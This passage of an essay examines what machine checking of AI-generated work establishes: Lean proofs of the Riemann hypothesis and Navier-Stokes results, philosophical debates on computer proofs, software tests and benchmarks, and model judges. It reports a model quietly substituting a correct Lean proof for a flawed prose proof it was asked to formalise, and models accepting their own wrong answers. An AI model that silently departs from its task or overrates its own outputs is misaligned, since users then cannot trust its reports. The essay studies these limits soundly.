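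To check that the code proves the right statement, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Checks with Comparator and a second tool showed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in that file. Sutherland found that the proof depends only on the three standard axioms.

Finally, several kernels checked the proof. Lean's own kernel accepted all 175,187 files in Sutherland's run. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate run at the University of Waterloo, in which nanoda, an independent kernel, checked 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations and found no errors. Two of the other kernels come with formal proofs of their own reliability. The joint statement says that Lean's official kernel had also checked the exported version of the proof, but Maier, writing a day later,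 describes that slow run as unfinished. By then, four other kernels had accepted the export, so the case for the proof did not depend on that run.

The kernels' agreement is good evidence against programming mistakes, because different people wrote them in different programming languages. But they all checked the same formal statement, so if Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis were wrong, they would all still have accepted the proof. The assurance that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis comes from the people who read the definitions and from cross-checks like Robin's inequality.

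Alpöge's release also contains four theorems about the generalised Riemann hypothesis. They cover Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Maier points out that mathematicians often use the same name for a claim about much broader families of functions. The new theorems do not prove that broader claim.

### An objection about a predicate that is always true

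J. L. Nielsen argued that the code contained no proof. Nielsen read part of it and found a condition that was meant to be about geometry but was defined as True, so every object meets it. Nielsen also found a trivial geometric model and some equations that held by definition, and concluded that the kernel had certified only the tautology that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself.

Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, agrees about the condition but rejects the conclusion. Much of his argument is pure logic. He constructs a small certificate from a proof of True and a proof that 5 = 2 + 3, then uses it to prove the equation. The equation is still proved even though the proof of True contributes nothing.

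The final theorem in Alpöge's code has no premises beyond those in the Riemann hypothesis. Nielsen's worry would be justified if the theorem depended on an impossible condition, because anything follows from a false premise, so "if False, then the Riemann hypothesis" would be worthless. A premise that is always true would be harmless, because "if True, then P" is equivalent to P. The kernel also didn't check the tautology that Nielsen described. "The Riemann hypothesis equals itself" is a different proposition with a different type, so a proof of it is not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

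The objection about equations that hold by definition is subtler. Part of the code compares two quantities by way of a third, called a height, and Nielsen complained that the height's definition was just a convenient formula. Schiller replies that mathematicians often choose an intermediate quantity to make a proof work. For instance, to prove that 2xy ≤ x² + y², one can define H as (x² + y²)/2. Since (x − y)² is never negative, xy ≤ H, and doubling both sides gives the result. Although H was chosen to fit, the proof is valid because the inequalities hold, which is what the kernel checks.

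Schiller also traced how the code uses the trivial condition. He compiled the whole library, which took just over 52 hours, and followed the final theorem back through the 1,478,219 items it depends on. These included the trivial condition but not a stricter version that is also in the code. The shortest chain from the theorem to the trivial condition has nine items, counting both ends. The proof builds certificates containing the trivial condition and passes them along, but Schiller found no step that extracts any information from that part. He did not test whether the proof would still compile without it, though the theorem doesn't depend on the answer.

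The same True made IsPrime a bad definition, and because IsPrime appeared in the theorem's statement, the error changed the theorem's meaning. But Nielsen's condition appears only inside the proof, among the parts that Pollack's reader can skip. Schiller confirmed that the final statement uses Mathlib's own definitions. He also wrote the hypothesis out in full and had Lean derive it from Alpöge's theorem.

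Nielsen identified a real problem with the code as an explanation. Its names suggest geometric ideas that some of the definitions do not contain, so they give little help to a reader who wants to know why the hypothesis is true.

### When the proof also exists in prose

The Riemann hypothesis proof came without a paper. More often, a model writes a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, then translates it into Lean (*autoformalisation*). People may then assume that the kernel has checked the prose.

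Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a valid formal proof may not confirm the prose proof it was meant to translate. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultra a correct theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with an incorrect proof. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which established the theorem but left the error in the prose proof.

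In another test, the prose proof was correct, but the model returned a proof that used a different argument. That proof helps someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not a student who wants to know whether their own argument works.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in a much more important proof. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up under a smooth outside force. It published a long paper and a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper concerns an equation Nφ = F, where N takes the derivative of φ in a fixed direction. In this lemma, controlling the first m derivatives of the solution φ requires controlling m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest result in the Lean code requires m + 5.

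The two versions come from different calculations. Both split F into waves, each with a frequency k, and solving the equation can multiply a wave by up to roughly |k|. In the paper, four extra derivatives of F give a factor of about 1/|k|⁴. Multiplying by |k| leaves terms of about 1/|k|³, which have a finite sum over a two-dimensional grid of frequencies. The Lean proof uses terms of size 1/|k|⁴ instead, so it needs one more derivative. That makes its lemma weaker, but evidently strong enough for the final theorem. The paper and the code also differ in both the formula and the argument for a bound on the effect of pressure.

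None of this casts doubt on the blow-up theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code shows it is correct, and they don't claim that the prose proof is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's m + 4 lemma cannot cite the Lean check as support for it. They would have to check the paper's argument or find someone who had. Bastounis and colleagues recommend that such papers be peer reviewed like any others, which seems right for the prose.

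Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is extremely difficult in principle, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. No program can do that task in every case. This rules out a perfect automatic translator for all possible texts. People can still compare a particular statement with its formal version, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis, or find a particular mismatch, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

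The gap also exists when someone turns formal code into prose. Rubinstein's page includes a 265-page draft that explains the Riemann hypothesis proof in more familiar terms. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further claims and proves none of them outright, so the prose proof is not yet complete, although the Lean theorem is.

### The proposition that acceptance supports

When Lean's kernel accepts a term, this most directly supports the modest claim that the term proves the given formal statement from the given axioms and definitions, by Lean's rules. If that claim were false, the kernel would very probably have rejected the term. The evidence that a lottery ticket has lost is different, because the odds against the ticket would be the same if it had won.

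To believe the formal statement, one must also accept that the axioms and rules are sound, and to believe the informal theorem, one must further accept that the formal statement expresses it. Both steps are well supported for the Riemann hypothesis, so people are justified in believing outright that every zero of the zeta function other than −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part ½. The checker's acceptance alone gives them no reason to believe a separate prose proof, a lemma that appears only in the prose, or whatever the names in the code suggest.

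We can add up the remaining sources of doubt. Suppose that, after all the checks, someone thinks there is a 0.01% chance that the logic, the kernels or the computers have failed, and a 0.5% chance that the formal statement says something other than the informal theorem. They should be at least 99.49% confident in the informal theorem, however unreliable the model that wrote the proof. More kernels could reduce only the first figure, because the second depends on how well people have read the formal statement. The second should be far below 0.5% for the Riemann hypothesis, whose short statement uses definitions that experts have vetted, and higher for a classification theorem that depends on thousands of lines of definitions that nobody is known to have checked.

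## Whether a checked proof that nobody understands gives knowledge

People can be justified in believing the Riemann hypothesis even though Alpöge, who released the proof, had not mastered large parts of the argument. Philosophers first faced a similar case in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. If some map needed a fifth colour, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken showed that it would have to contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions, then used a computer to show that none of these can occur in a smallest such map. The computer ran for over a month, and nobody could follow all its steps by hand. Appel and Haken later said that mathematicians who had not followed the subject were "rather dismayed" by this use of computers.

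### Tymoczko and Burge

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians know the four-colour theorem only empirically, meaning partly on the strength of observation. Mathematical knowledge is traditionally *a priori*, resting on reasoning alone. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can survey the whole proof, so anyone who believes the theorem relies on the claim that carefully written programs reliably give true results.
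2. This claim is about the reliability of equipment, and only experience can support it.
3. Knowledge that relies on an empirical claim is itself empirical.

Tymoczko did not deny that mathematicians know the theorem, but he thought the kind of warrant they have was limited by "the uncertainty of our instruments", a phrase quoted in the lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*.

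One reply is that human proofs also depend on memory and trust. A mathematician halfway through a long proof relies on her memory of having proved a lemma that morning, and she cites theorems whose proofs she has never read. Granville (2023), in *Proof in the Time of Machines*, describes experienced researchers as building on a library of results that they "assume and hope is correct". If relying on a computer makes knowledge empirical, relying on memory and colleagues should too, which would make most advanced mathematics empirical. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted this in 1980 and concluded that Appel and Haken's proof was nothing new philosophically.

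Tyler Burge drew the opposite conclusion in 1998. He started from the same comparison with memory, but denied that either memory or the computer makes the knowledge empirical:

1. Someone who seems to remember proving a lemma is entitled to rely on it without first testing their memory.
2. The same holds for any resource that people use to carry out reasoning, unless they have grounds to distrust it.
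3. Appel and Haken's program was such a resource, because it did the checking they would have done by hand, using a method they understood.

They could therefore accept the program's printout without a premise about the reliability of computers. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains that an *entitlement*, in Burge's sense, is a warrant that people can have without being able to cite reasons. The mathematician's memory only keeps her lemma available and adds nothing to the case for it, so her paper will contain the lemma's proof and no evidence about her memory. A thermometer, unlike memory or the program, supplies new information about the world.

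An entitlement can be lost, as Appel and Haken's would have been if they had learned that their computer was malfunctioning. Engineers had to test the computer first, but Duede and Davey argue that the tests showed it could carry out the reasoning and were not premises in the argument for the theorem. This is plausible for a user with no reason for doubt, but less convincing for someone who knows that Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof in July 2026. To trust Lean again, that person needs empirical evidence that the programmers fixed the bug or that other kernels agree. Tymoczko may therefore be right about such users, though their warrant can still be very strong.

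Burge contrasts the program with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. A good track record would give people inductive grounds for believing the genius, but not the entitlement that Appel and Haken had. Duede and Davey extend this to neural networks. Suppose a network had never misclassified a graph and reported that all 1,834 cases were fine. Mathematicians would have strong inductive grounds for believing it, but they could not treat it as carrying out their own reasoning, because nobody would know what procedure it had followed. Duede and Davey hold that mathematicians would gain a priori knowledge if the network instead wrote out a proof and a checker with an understandable method accepted it, even if the proof was too long for anyone to read.

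### What other mathematicians do with a proof

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a proof becomes credible only through what other mathematicians do with it. Its author explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to referees. Readers then restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. Mathematicians can find errors at any stage. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it eleven years later.

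De Millo and colleagues mainly attacked formal proofs that computer programs work correctly. They argued that these proofs were too long and tedious to read, so nobody would restate, generalise or reuse them, and they could never gain credibility the way theorems do. In a comment on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport says their paper made some excellent observations but reached wrong conclusions about verification.

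One of the paper's own examples shows a weakness in its argument. An American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same homotopy group, an algebraic object that describes a space. They exchanged proofs, and although each group badly wanted to find a mistake in the other's, neither could. Opinion shifted after a third group obtained an independent proof that supported the Americans. A proof checker would have helped, because formal versions of the two contradictory proofs could not both have passed unless the logic or the checker was faulty.

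On the day Alpöge released his Lean code, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models.

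Machine checking takes over some parts of the social process and leaves others undone:

| Part of the process | What happens with a proof checker |
|---|---|
| Finding invalid steps | The kernel does this more thoroughly than referees |
| Choosing the right definitions | People still have to do this |
| Restating the proof in one's own terms | Nobody needs to do this to confirm the theorem, so it may not happen |
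| Using the theorem in other proofs | Anyone can cite it without reading its proof |
| Generalising the argument and connecting it with other fields | This mostly waits until somebody understands the argument |

DeMillo and Lipton, two of the three 1979 authors, returned to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI released its 722 papers. They illustrate the problem of definitions with Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to settle on a definition that excludes such cases. A proof checker would have rejected a proof that the formula holds for all these solids, but people would still have had to decide which solids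 the theorem should cover.

DeMillo and Lipton also argue that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, "verified" or "not verified", and that a proof has effectively no use if a graduate student can't learn a new way of thinking from it. This goes too far. In 1976 Gary Miller devised a test for primes whose correctness depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Eric Bach later showed that, under the hypothesis, the test needs to try only the bases up to 2(ln n)² to settle whether n is prime. For a number as large as 2^67 − 1, that means bases up to about 4,300. Before November 2026, a number that passed was prime *if* the hypothesis was true. Now people can drop the "if" without understanding a line of Alpöge's code. (Other tests never needed the hypothesis, but they are slower or more complicated.)

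DeMillo and Lipton answer in advance that nobody systematically goes through mathematics removing such conditions, and that the conditional theorems were valid anyway. But someone who wants to know whether a particular number is prime needs the condition removed. DeMillo and Lipton do accept that Lean checks offer grounds for "rational inference". Their stronger complaint is that reading and explaining hundreds of machine-written papers takes mathematicians a great deal of time, which OpenAI had no right to demand.

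### Believing without claiming to know

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, distinguishes belief from knowledge. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he says he believes claims verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he does not know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

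Friedman takes this standard from Descartes, who resolved to accept only what he could not doubt. He thinks it is too strict for most subjects but workable in mathematics, whose objects are abstract. In an example he borrows from David Bessis, people who hear that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points can try to picture a third, and they become convinced when they fail. Lean does part of this testing by rejecting any step that does not follow, but a reader who sees only the certificate has not tried to doubt the result.

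Friedman is right that most people who believe a Lean-checked theorem are trusting someone. Most will never compile Alpöge's code, so they rely on other people's reports that the checks succeeded. Those who run a kernel themselves still rely on its programmers. But this trust can be well founded, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

His denial of knowledge depends on the Cartesian standard. By that standard, he also does not know any theorem he cites without having studied its proof, and few mathematicians could limit themselves to theorems whose proofs they have studied. The standard is good advice for someone who wants to understand mathematics, but fallibilists need not accept it as a definition of knowledge.

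### Verified but rootless

Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, describe many AI results as "verified but rootless". They draw on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that explicit knowledge always depends on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot fully put into words. A result is rootless if it meets three conditions:

1. It is stated openly and others can check it.
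2. There is no record of how to reach it that a person can retrace, changing a step to see what follows.
3. Nobody yet has the feel for it that they would need to extend it, teach it or judge its importance.

A short proof can be rootless too. In July 2026 someone using Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture states that if a polynomial map's Jacobian is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can reverse it. The Jacobian measures how much a map stretches or shrinks volume near each point. Checking the counterexample takes only a brief calculation. But a general map of degree seven in three variables has 360 coefficients, and making its Jacobian constant means satisfying 1,329 equations, so finding such a map seemed a remarkable coincidence. People can survey the whole calculation, so Tymoczko's worry does not arise,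 but at first nobody could explain why the counterexample worked. The mathematician Terence Tao then wrote an explanation that removed most of the apparent coincidences, though one still lacked a fully satisfactory geometric account.

Chuma and colleagues also explain why checking may discourage this kind of work. When people could confirm a proof only by reading it, they came to understand it along the way. A certificate removes that reason to read, while people still have reason to scrutinize a persuasive claim that hasn't been checked. Human proofs can have a similar effect. After William Thurston classified foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, others struggled to follow his terse papers, and people began leaving the field within a couple of years.

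A checked proof can be more or less well understood, as three results announced on 20 November 2026 illustrate. All three have Lean proofs and made heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks them by how "digested" they are. The proof that solutions of the Euler equations for fluid flow can blow up comes first because it is readable. The corresponding Navier–Stokes proof is technically readable and has a clear strategy, which is to build an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies nearby, but it still needs a properly written exposition. The generalised Riemann hypothesis comes last because its proof existed only in Lean.

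In September, Tao (2026) warned that an AI solution could "contaminate" the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters already have good methods for computing fluid flow, so he did not expect an answer to change their work much. Much of the problem's value lay in the mathematics that people might develop while solving it.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, similarly distinguish an answer from a solution. They accept that a Lean proof "secures certainty", but say that a solution also needs an argument people can understand and use. They say the opposite failing is just as serious, since a brilliant idea without a complete proof can also block progress. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres was readable but very hard to check. He led a project to formalise it, which he estimates took about 20 work-years.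 He writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation.

### That it is true, and why

Both sides can be right, because people want several things from a proof. For example, 2^15 − 1 is 32,767, and multiplying 7 by 4,681 shows that it is composite, but not why. It is composite because 15 = 3 × 5, and 2^(ab) − 1 is always divisible by 2^a − 1. Someone who understands this, unlike someone who has only the two factors of 32,767, can also see at once that 2^21 − 1 is divisible by 7 and 127.

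A checker can justify people's belief that the theorem is true if they run the checks and read the statement themselves, or if they sensibly trust the report of someone who has. Alpöge relies on the checks like everyone else for the parts of his proof that he hasn't mastered.

**Knowing that the theorem is true** also requires that it be true and that the belief not be right merely by luck. That luck could come from the formal statement. Mathlib's early version of the Riemann hypothesis would have been false without a lucky junk value. If someone had proved that version, a reader who had never thought about the value could have had a justified and true belief that was right partly by luck. The 2026 proof uses the corrected statement, so this objection does not apply to it. Unless knowledge requires Friedman's kind of personal conviction, people who rely on the checks now know that the hypothesis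 is true. Chuma and colleagues cite a comparable case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which a student knows Pythagoras' theorem from a teacher without grasping why it holds.

A checker's acceptance does not give anyone knowledge of why a theorem is true. The kernel would accept both a proof about 2^15 − 1 that used the general rule and one that only multiplied 7 by 4,681. People can still study the accepted code to find an explanation. Tao's first impression is that Alpöge's proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which connects number theory with other fields. He notes that mathematicians can at least ask its human author for help. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

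Anyone can use a checked theorem as a step in another proof, but adapting its argument to a new problem usually takes understanding. A checker can help, because someone can change a step, run the code again and see where it fails, which is part of what Chuma and colleagues mean by retracing a route. But the checker doesn't show which changes are worth trying. A language model might adapt the proof before any person understands it. The people best able to extend the argument at first could then be those with access to the model, which for this proof was internal to Anthropic.

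## Checking claims about the world

A proof checker can work entirely from text in a computer, because the axioms, the statement and the proof are all text. A claim that a bridge is 300 metres long is about a physical object, which a program cannot take as input, so anyone checking the claim must compare it with evidence, such as a survey. The surveyor may have made a mistake, the survey may cover only the main span, or the person checking may mistake feet for metres. A second survey might reveal the error, but it could go wrong in the same ways.

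People mostly check machine outputs of this kind by running a program, consulting sources, asking another model or doing an experiment.

### Testing a program

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Suppose a model writes a program to identify leap years that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4. It passes tests for 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2024 but is wrong about 1900 and 2100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* compares a test to an experiment that tries to falsify the hypothesis that the program is correct. One failure can refute the hypothesis, but no number of passes can prove it unless they cover every input, which is rarely possible. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, and trying a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years.

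*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 33 studies of how well tests identify correct patches (a patch is a change meant to fix a fault). Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the project's code, then writes a patch. The patch counts as a success if it passes the tests selected for that problem.

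In one of the audited studies, researchers ran all the developers' tests on 877 patches that had passed a selection of them, and 68 (7.8%) failed. They also searched for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the developers' own fix, and found some for 260 patches, including 215 that the developers' tests had not caught. These differences are not necessarily errors, because correct programs can behave differently where the requirements leave a choice. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51.

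Another team wrote stronger tests for the same 500 problems, and these rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed the old ones (2,184 of 11,041). *SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that of 100 rejected patches, 47 had errors in their logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others. Stronger tests can also reject good patches. For 53 of the problems, the team found that its new tests required a detail specific to the developers' fix, and it revised or removed those tests before counting.

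The software that runs the tests can fail too. Wu and colleagues describe an early experiment on repairing PHP, a programming language, in which the repaired program was used to help evaluate its own test results.

Models often write their own tests and revise a patch until it passes, but if a model misunderstands the problem, the error can affect both the patch and the tests. In one study, 229 of the first patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, passed program-generated tests, but 50 of these failed the hidden tests. After revision, 251 passed the generated tests and 64 of these failed the hidden ones. This was a net increase of eight patches that passed both sets of tests and 14 that passed only the generated ones.

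### Proving a program correct

Programmers can write a *specification*, a formal statement of what a program should do, and prove that the program meets it for every input. C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of this method, held that people could in principle work out everything a program will do from its text by deduction alone.

Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, argued that this was a confusion. His argument runs roughly as follows:

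1. An algorithm is an abstract object, and people can prove things about abstract objects with certainty.
2. A running program is part of a physical system, and people can learn how a physical system behaves only from experience, which never gives certainty.
3. No proof can therefore guarantee what a running program will do.

Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". His argument would apply even if everybody read proofs about programs, which De Millo and colleagues had complained nobody would do.

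Many computer scientists were furious. One letter in reply, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused Fetzer of inventing the goal of an absolute guarantee. Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports a more careful answer from three specialists, Bevier, Smith and Young. They admitted that a physical logic gate does not always behave like the mathematical function it represents, but argued that if this made proofs about computers worthless, it would make mathematical physics worthless too. They wanted accurate predictions, which do not require certainty.

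Barwise sides partly with Fetzer. A theorem about a program is a theorem about a mathematical model of the computer, and he thinks people in the field often confused the model with the machine. But he holds that applied mathematics can provide "justified true belief" where there is good evidence that the model fits. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether.

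Fetzer was right that a proof can't make it certain how a program will behave on a physical machine, and Hoare's statement shows that he was answering a view someone actually held. A fallibilist can accept his whole argument and still believe, with justification, that a verified program will work. But some of the support for that belief has to come from experience of the machine and of any software that the proof takes for granted.

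*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip, a program that compresses and unpacks files. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip and proved theorems about it in Lean. According to one of the main theorems, compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. (This theorem alone would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged both times.) The programmer running the test removed the theorems, so as not to reveal that the code was verified, and had an AI agent attack the program. The agent ran it more than 105 million times on generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

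One bug was in the code that reads an archive's headers, and nobody had proved anything about that code. A 156-byte file can have a header that lists the size of its contents as several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. The program then tries to reserve that much memory and crashes.

The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs use. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. It keeps this number in 64 bits, so the count returns to zero after 2^64 − 1, and n + 24 can be smaller than n, which is impossible for natural numbers. When n = 2^64 − 1, the sum is 23. The program may then write far more than 23 bytes into the space, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

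Neither bug contradicts a theorem, because the proofs did not cover the header reader and they assumed that the runtime worked. Programmers could verify both components, but the new proofs would still assume that the processor works. Paulson reports that the developers of seL4, a fully verified operating-system kernel, still test its speed, the code that their proofs assume is correct, and whether its functions do what people intended.

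### Comparing a claim with sources

An ordinary program can check whether a cited document exists and contains the quoted words. It is harder to tell whether the document supports the claim, and a language model asked to answer from a document may use what it remembers instead. Ren (2026) tested for this in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, using tables with deliberately altered figures. One table gave Mont Blanc a height of 4,500 metres, which made it lower than Monte Rosa at 4,634. On 20 questions about tables with small changes like this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the table 10 times when it could only read the table and 18 times when it also had tools for looking up figures.

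Ren's system, EG-VAR, followed the altered tables every time. It has four layers:

1. Tools look up cells or calculate totals, and the system records each query with its result.
2. Translation rules connect what a table stores with what it means. For example, a cell may contain the word "alabama", while the claim is that Alabama has the highest rate of new HIV infections. Somebody has to decide, once for each table, which entries support which claims.
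3. Lean's kernel marks a claim as verified only if it follows from recorded tool results by those rules.
4. A language model proposes an answer and a proof. It cannot invent a tool result or add an axiom, and if it never finds a proof that the kernel accepts, the system gives no answer.

Evidence in EG-VAR has one of four grades: verified, supported, plausible or speculative. The system may lower a grade, for instance because a source is out of date, but never raise it. A conclusion cannot have a higher grade than its weakest premise, however many steps of reasoning lead to it. If a city's population is verified but its area is only plausible, its population density is at most plausible.

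Grades are not probabilities, though. A conclusion that needs ten independent premises, each 99% likely, may be only about 90% likely, even though all ten could have the top grade. The rule can also be too strict, since two independent sources that are each merely plausible support a claim more strongly when they agree than either does alone.

Ren tested the system on 120 unambiguous claims about tables, giving it a correct formal version of each claim. It got all 120 right, while the same model got 114 with the same tools and 107 with only the table. When a language model had to write the formal versions, the system got 84.2% right with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 87.5% with Claude Opus. Translation errors accounted for 3.3% and 1.7% of the claims, and most of the other losses were claims that turned out to be ambiguous or that the system didn't answer. With Sonnet, the full system therefore got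 101 claims right, fewer than the 114 the model got with tools alone, although its accepted answers come with a record that others can check.

Ren's guarantees do not cover three kinds of error: a formal claim that doesn't match the words, a wrong translation rule, and wrong data in the source. The altered tables show how much the last exclusion matters. Mont Blanc is about 4,800 metres high, so a model that ignored the altered table answered correctly, while EG-VAR verified a false answer. EG-VAR's acceptance supports only the claim that the table, read by the agreed rules, gives this answer, so believing the answer also requires reason to trust the table.

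Unlike a table, the scientific literature is too large for anyone to be sure of having found everything relevant. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProClaim, which searches for papers, extracts relevant facts and gives one of three verdicts. "Support" means that the evidence is enough to conclude that the claim is true or very likely true. "Uncertain" means that there is relevant evidence but it is inconclusive. "Refute" means either that the evidence contradicts the claim or that a thorough search has found nothing to support it. Ai and colleagues explain that "refute" is a judgement about whether the evidence warrants accepting the claim, not an assertion that the claim is false.

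Under ProClaim's definitions, a claim counts as refuted if a thorough search finds no evidence for it. That is a defensible standard for editors of a scientific database, who should leave out unsupported claims, but most readers will take "refuted" to mean "shown to be false". In February 2020, when Richardson's team proposed baricitinib for Covid-19, nobody had yet tested the drug on patients with the disease. The claim that it reduced deaths would therefore have counted as refuted, although later trials showed that it was true.

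Failing to find support for a claim is stronger evidence against it when the search was more likely to find support if the claim were true. Suppose a search finds apparent support for 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones. If a claim had a 50% probability of being true before the search, finding nothing lowers that to about 10%. If the search finds support for only 20% of true claims, and still 5% of false ones, the probability falls only to about 46%.

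Shallow searches do cause errors of this kind. Ai and colleagues compared verdicts on 406 molecular biology claims with labels derived from expert databases. A model that read one abstract chosen by experts agreed with the label 60.3% of the time, and one that read five abstracts from an automatic search agreed 52.2% of the time. Both gave too many "refute" verdicts. ProClaim, which keeps searching until a separate program rates the evidence as sufficient, agreed with 73% of the labels on a larger set of 718 claims. Two general-purpose agents agreed with 68%.

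The experts' labels can change as well. Many claims that the databases now reject were once published, including reports of planets that turned out to be false detections. A perfect reader of the literature would have accepted some of these claims at the time.

### Asking another model

People also give a model the question and the answer, sometimes with a document, and ask whether the answer is right. Acceptance then means only that the model judged the answer right, so how strongly it supports the answer depends on how well the model judges.

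Gupta and Joshi report that one model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. By the odds rule, its acceptance raises the probability that a claim is correct from 40% to about 62%. Another judge accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones, and its acceptance would raise the same probability to about 95%. However, researchers had created the wrong answers in the second test artificially, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

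Many judges lean towards accepting. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the mistakes by the three best small judges were acceptances of wrong answers. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) found the opposite tendency in two judges assessing simple factual claims. They accepted only 5.9% and 4.0% of false claims about known facts, but they also rejected many true ones. The 4.0% rate came from the weaker model, which the researchers had included as a deliberately poor judge. A low false-accept rate alone therefore does not show skill, since a judge that rejected everything would have a rate of zero.

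Models are worse at catching their own errors than each other's. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, then had each model judge all the wrong answers, including its own. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models', even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was overall and how convincing each model's errors were.

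In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine kinds of task. They measured a judge's usefulness by its *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. In the example that began with 400 right answers out of 1,000, the gain is 85.7% − 40%, or 45.7 percentage points. Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a judge in a different model family. Models that were better at solving the problems did not gain more from checking themselves, and they were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

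Lu and colleagues suggest that some newer models check themselves while they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from one family, Qwen3, but in only 1–2% of outputs from two older families. If so, the errors left in a finished answer are those the model's own checking missed. Lu and colleagues used models that anyone can download, none of them among today's strongest, so the size of the gains may have changed.

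The main argument for model judges is that they cost less than other checks. A judge can read thousands of answers overnight and assess things that no simple rule covers, such as whether a paragraph supports a conclusion. If somebody has measured its error rates on similar answers, its acceptance of an answer is evidence that the answer is correct, and people can save more expensive checks for the answers it rejects or the ones that matter most.

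Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that self-checks and model judges measure "internal model states" and have no connection to an external truth. This is too strong, because a model's internal state can vary with the truth, much as a thermometer's varies with the temperature.

The objection applies better to the word "verification", since two models may agree only because they share an error. "Verified" suggests that somebody consulted evidence about the claim itself. A reader who is told "A second model agreed, and it accepts about 6% of wrong answers of this kind" knows what happened and how much the agreement counts for. If the second model does read a document, it is comparing the claim with a source, which it may misread.

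### Doing an experiment

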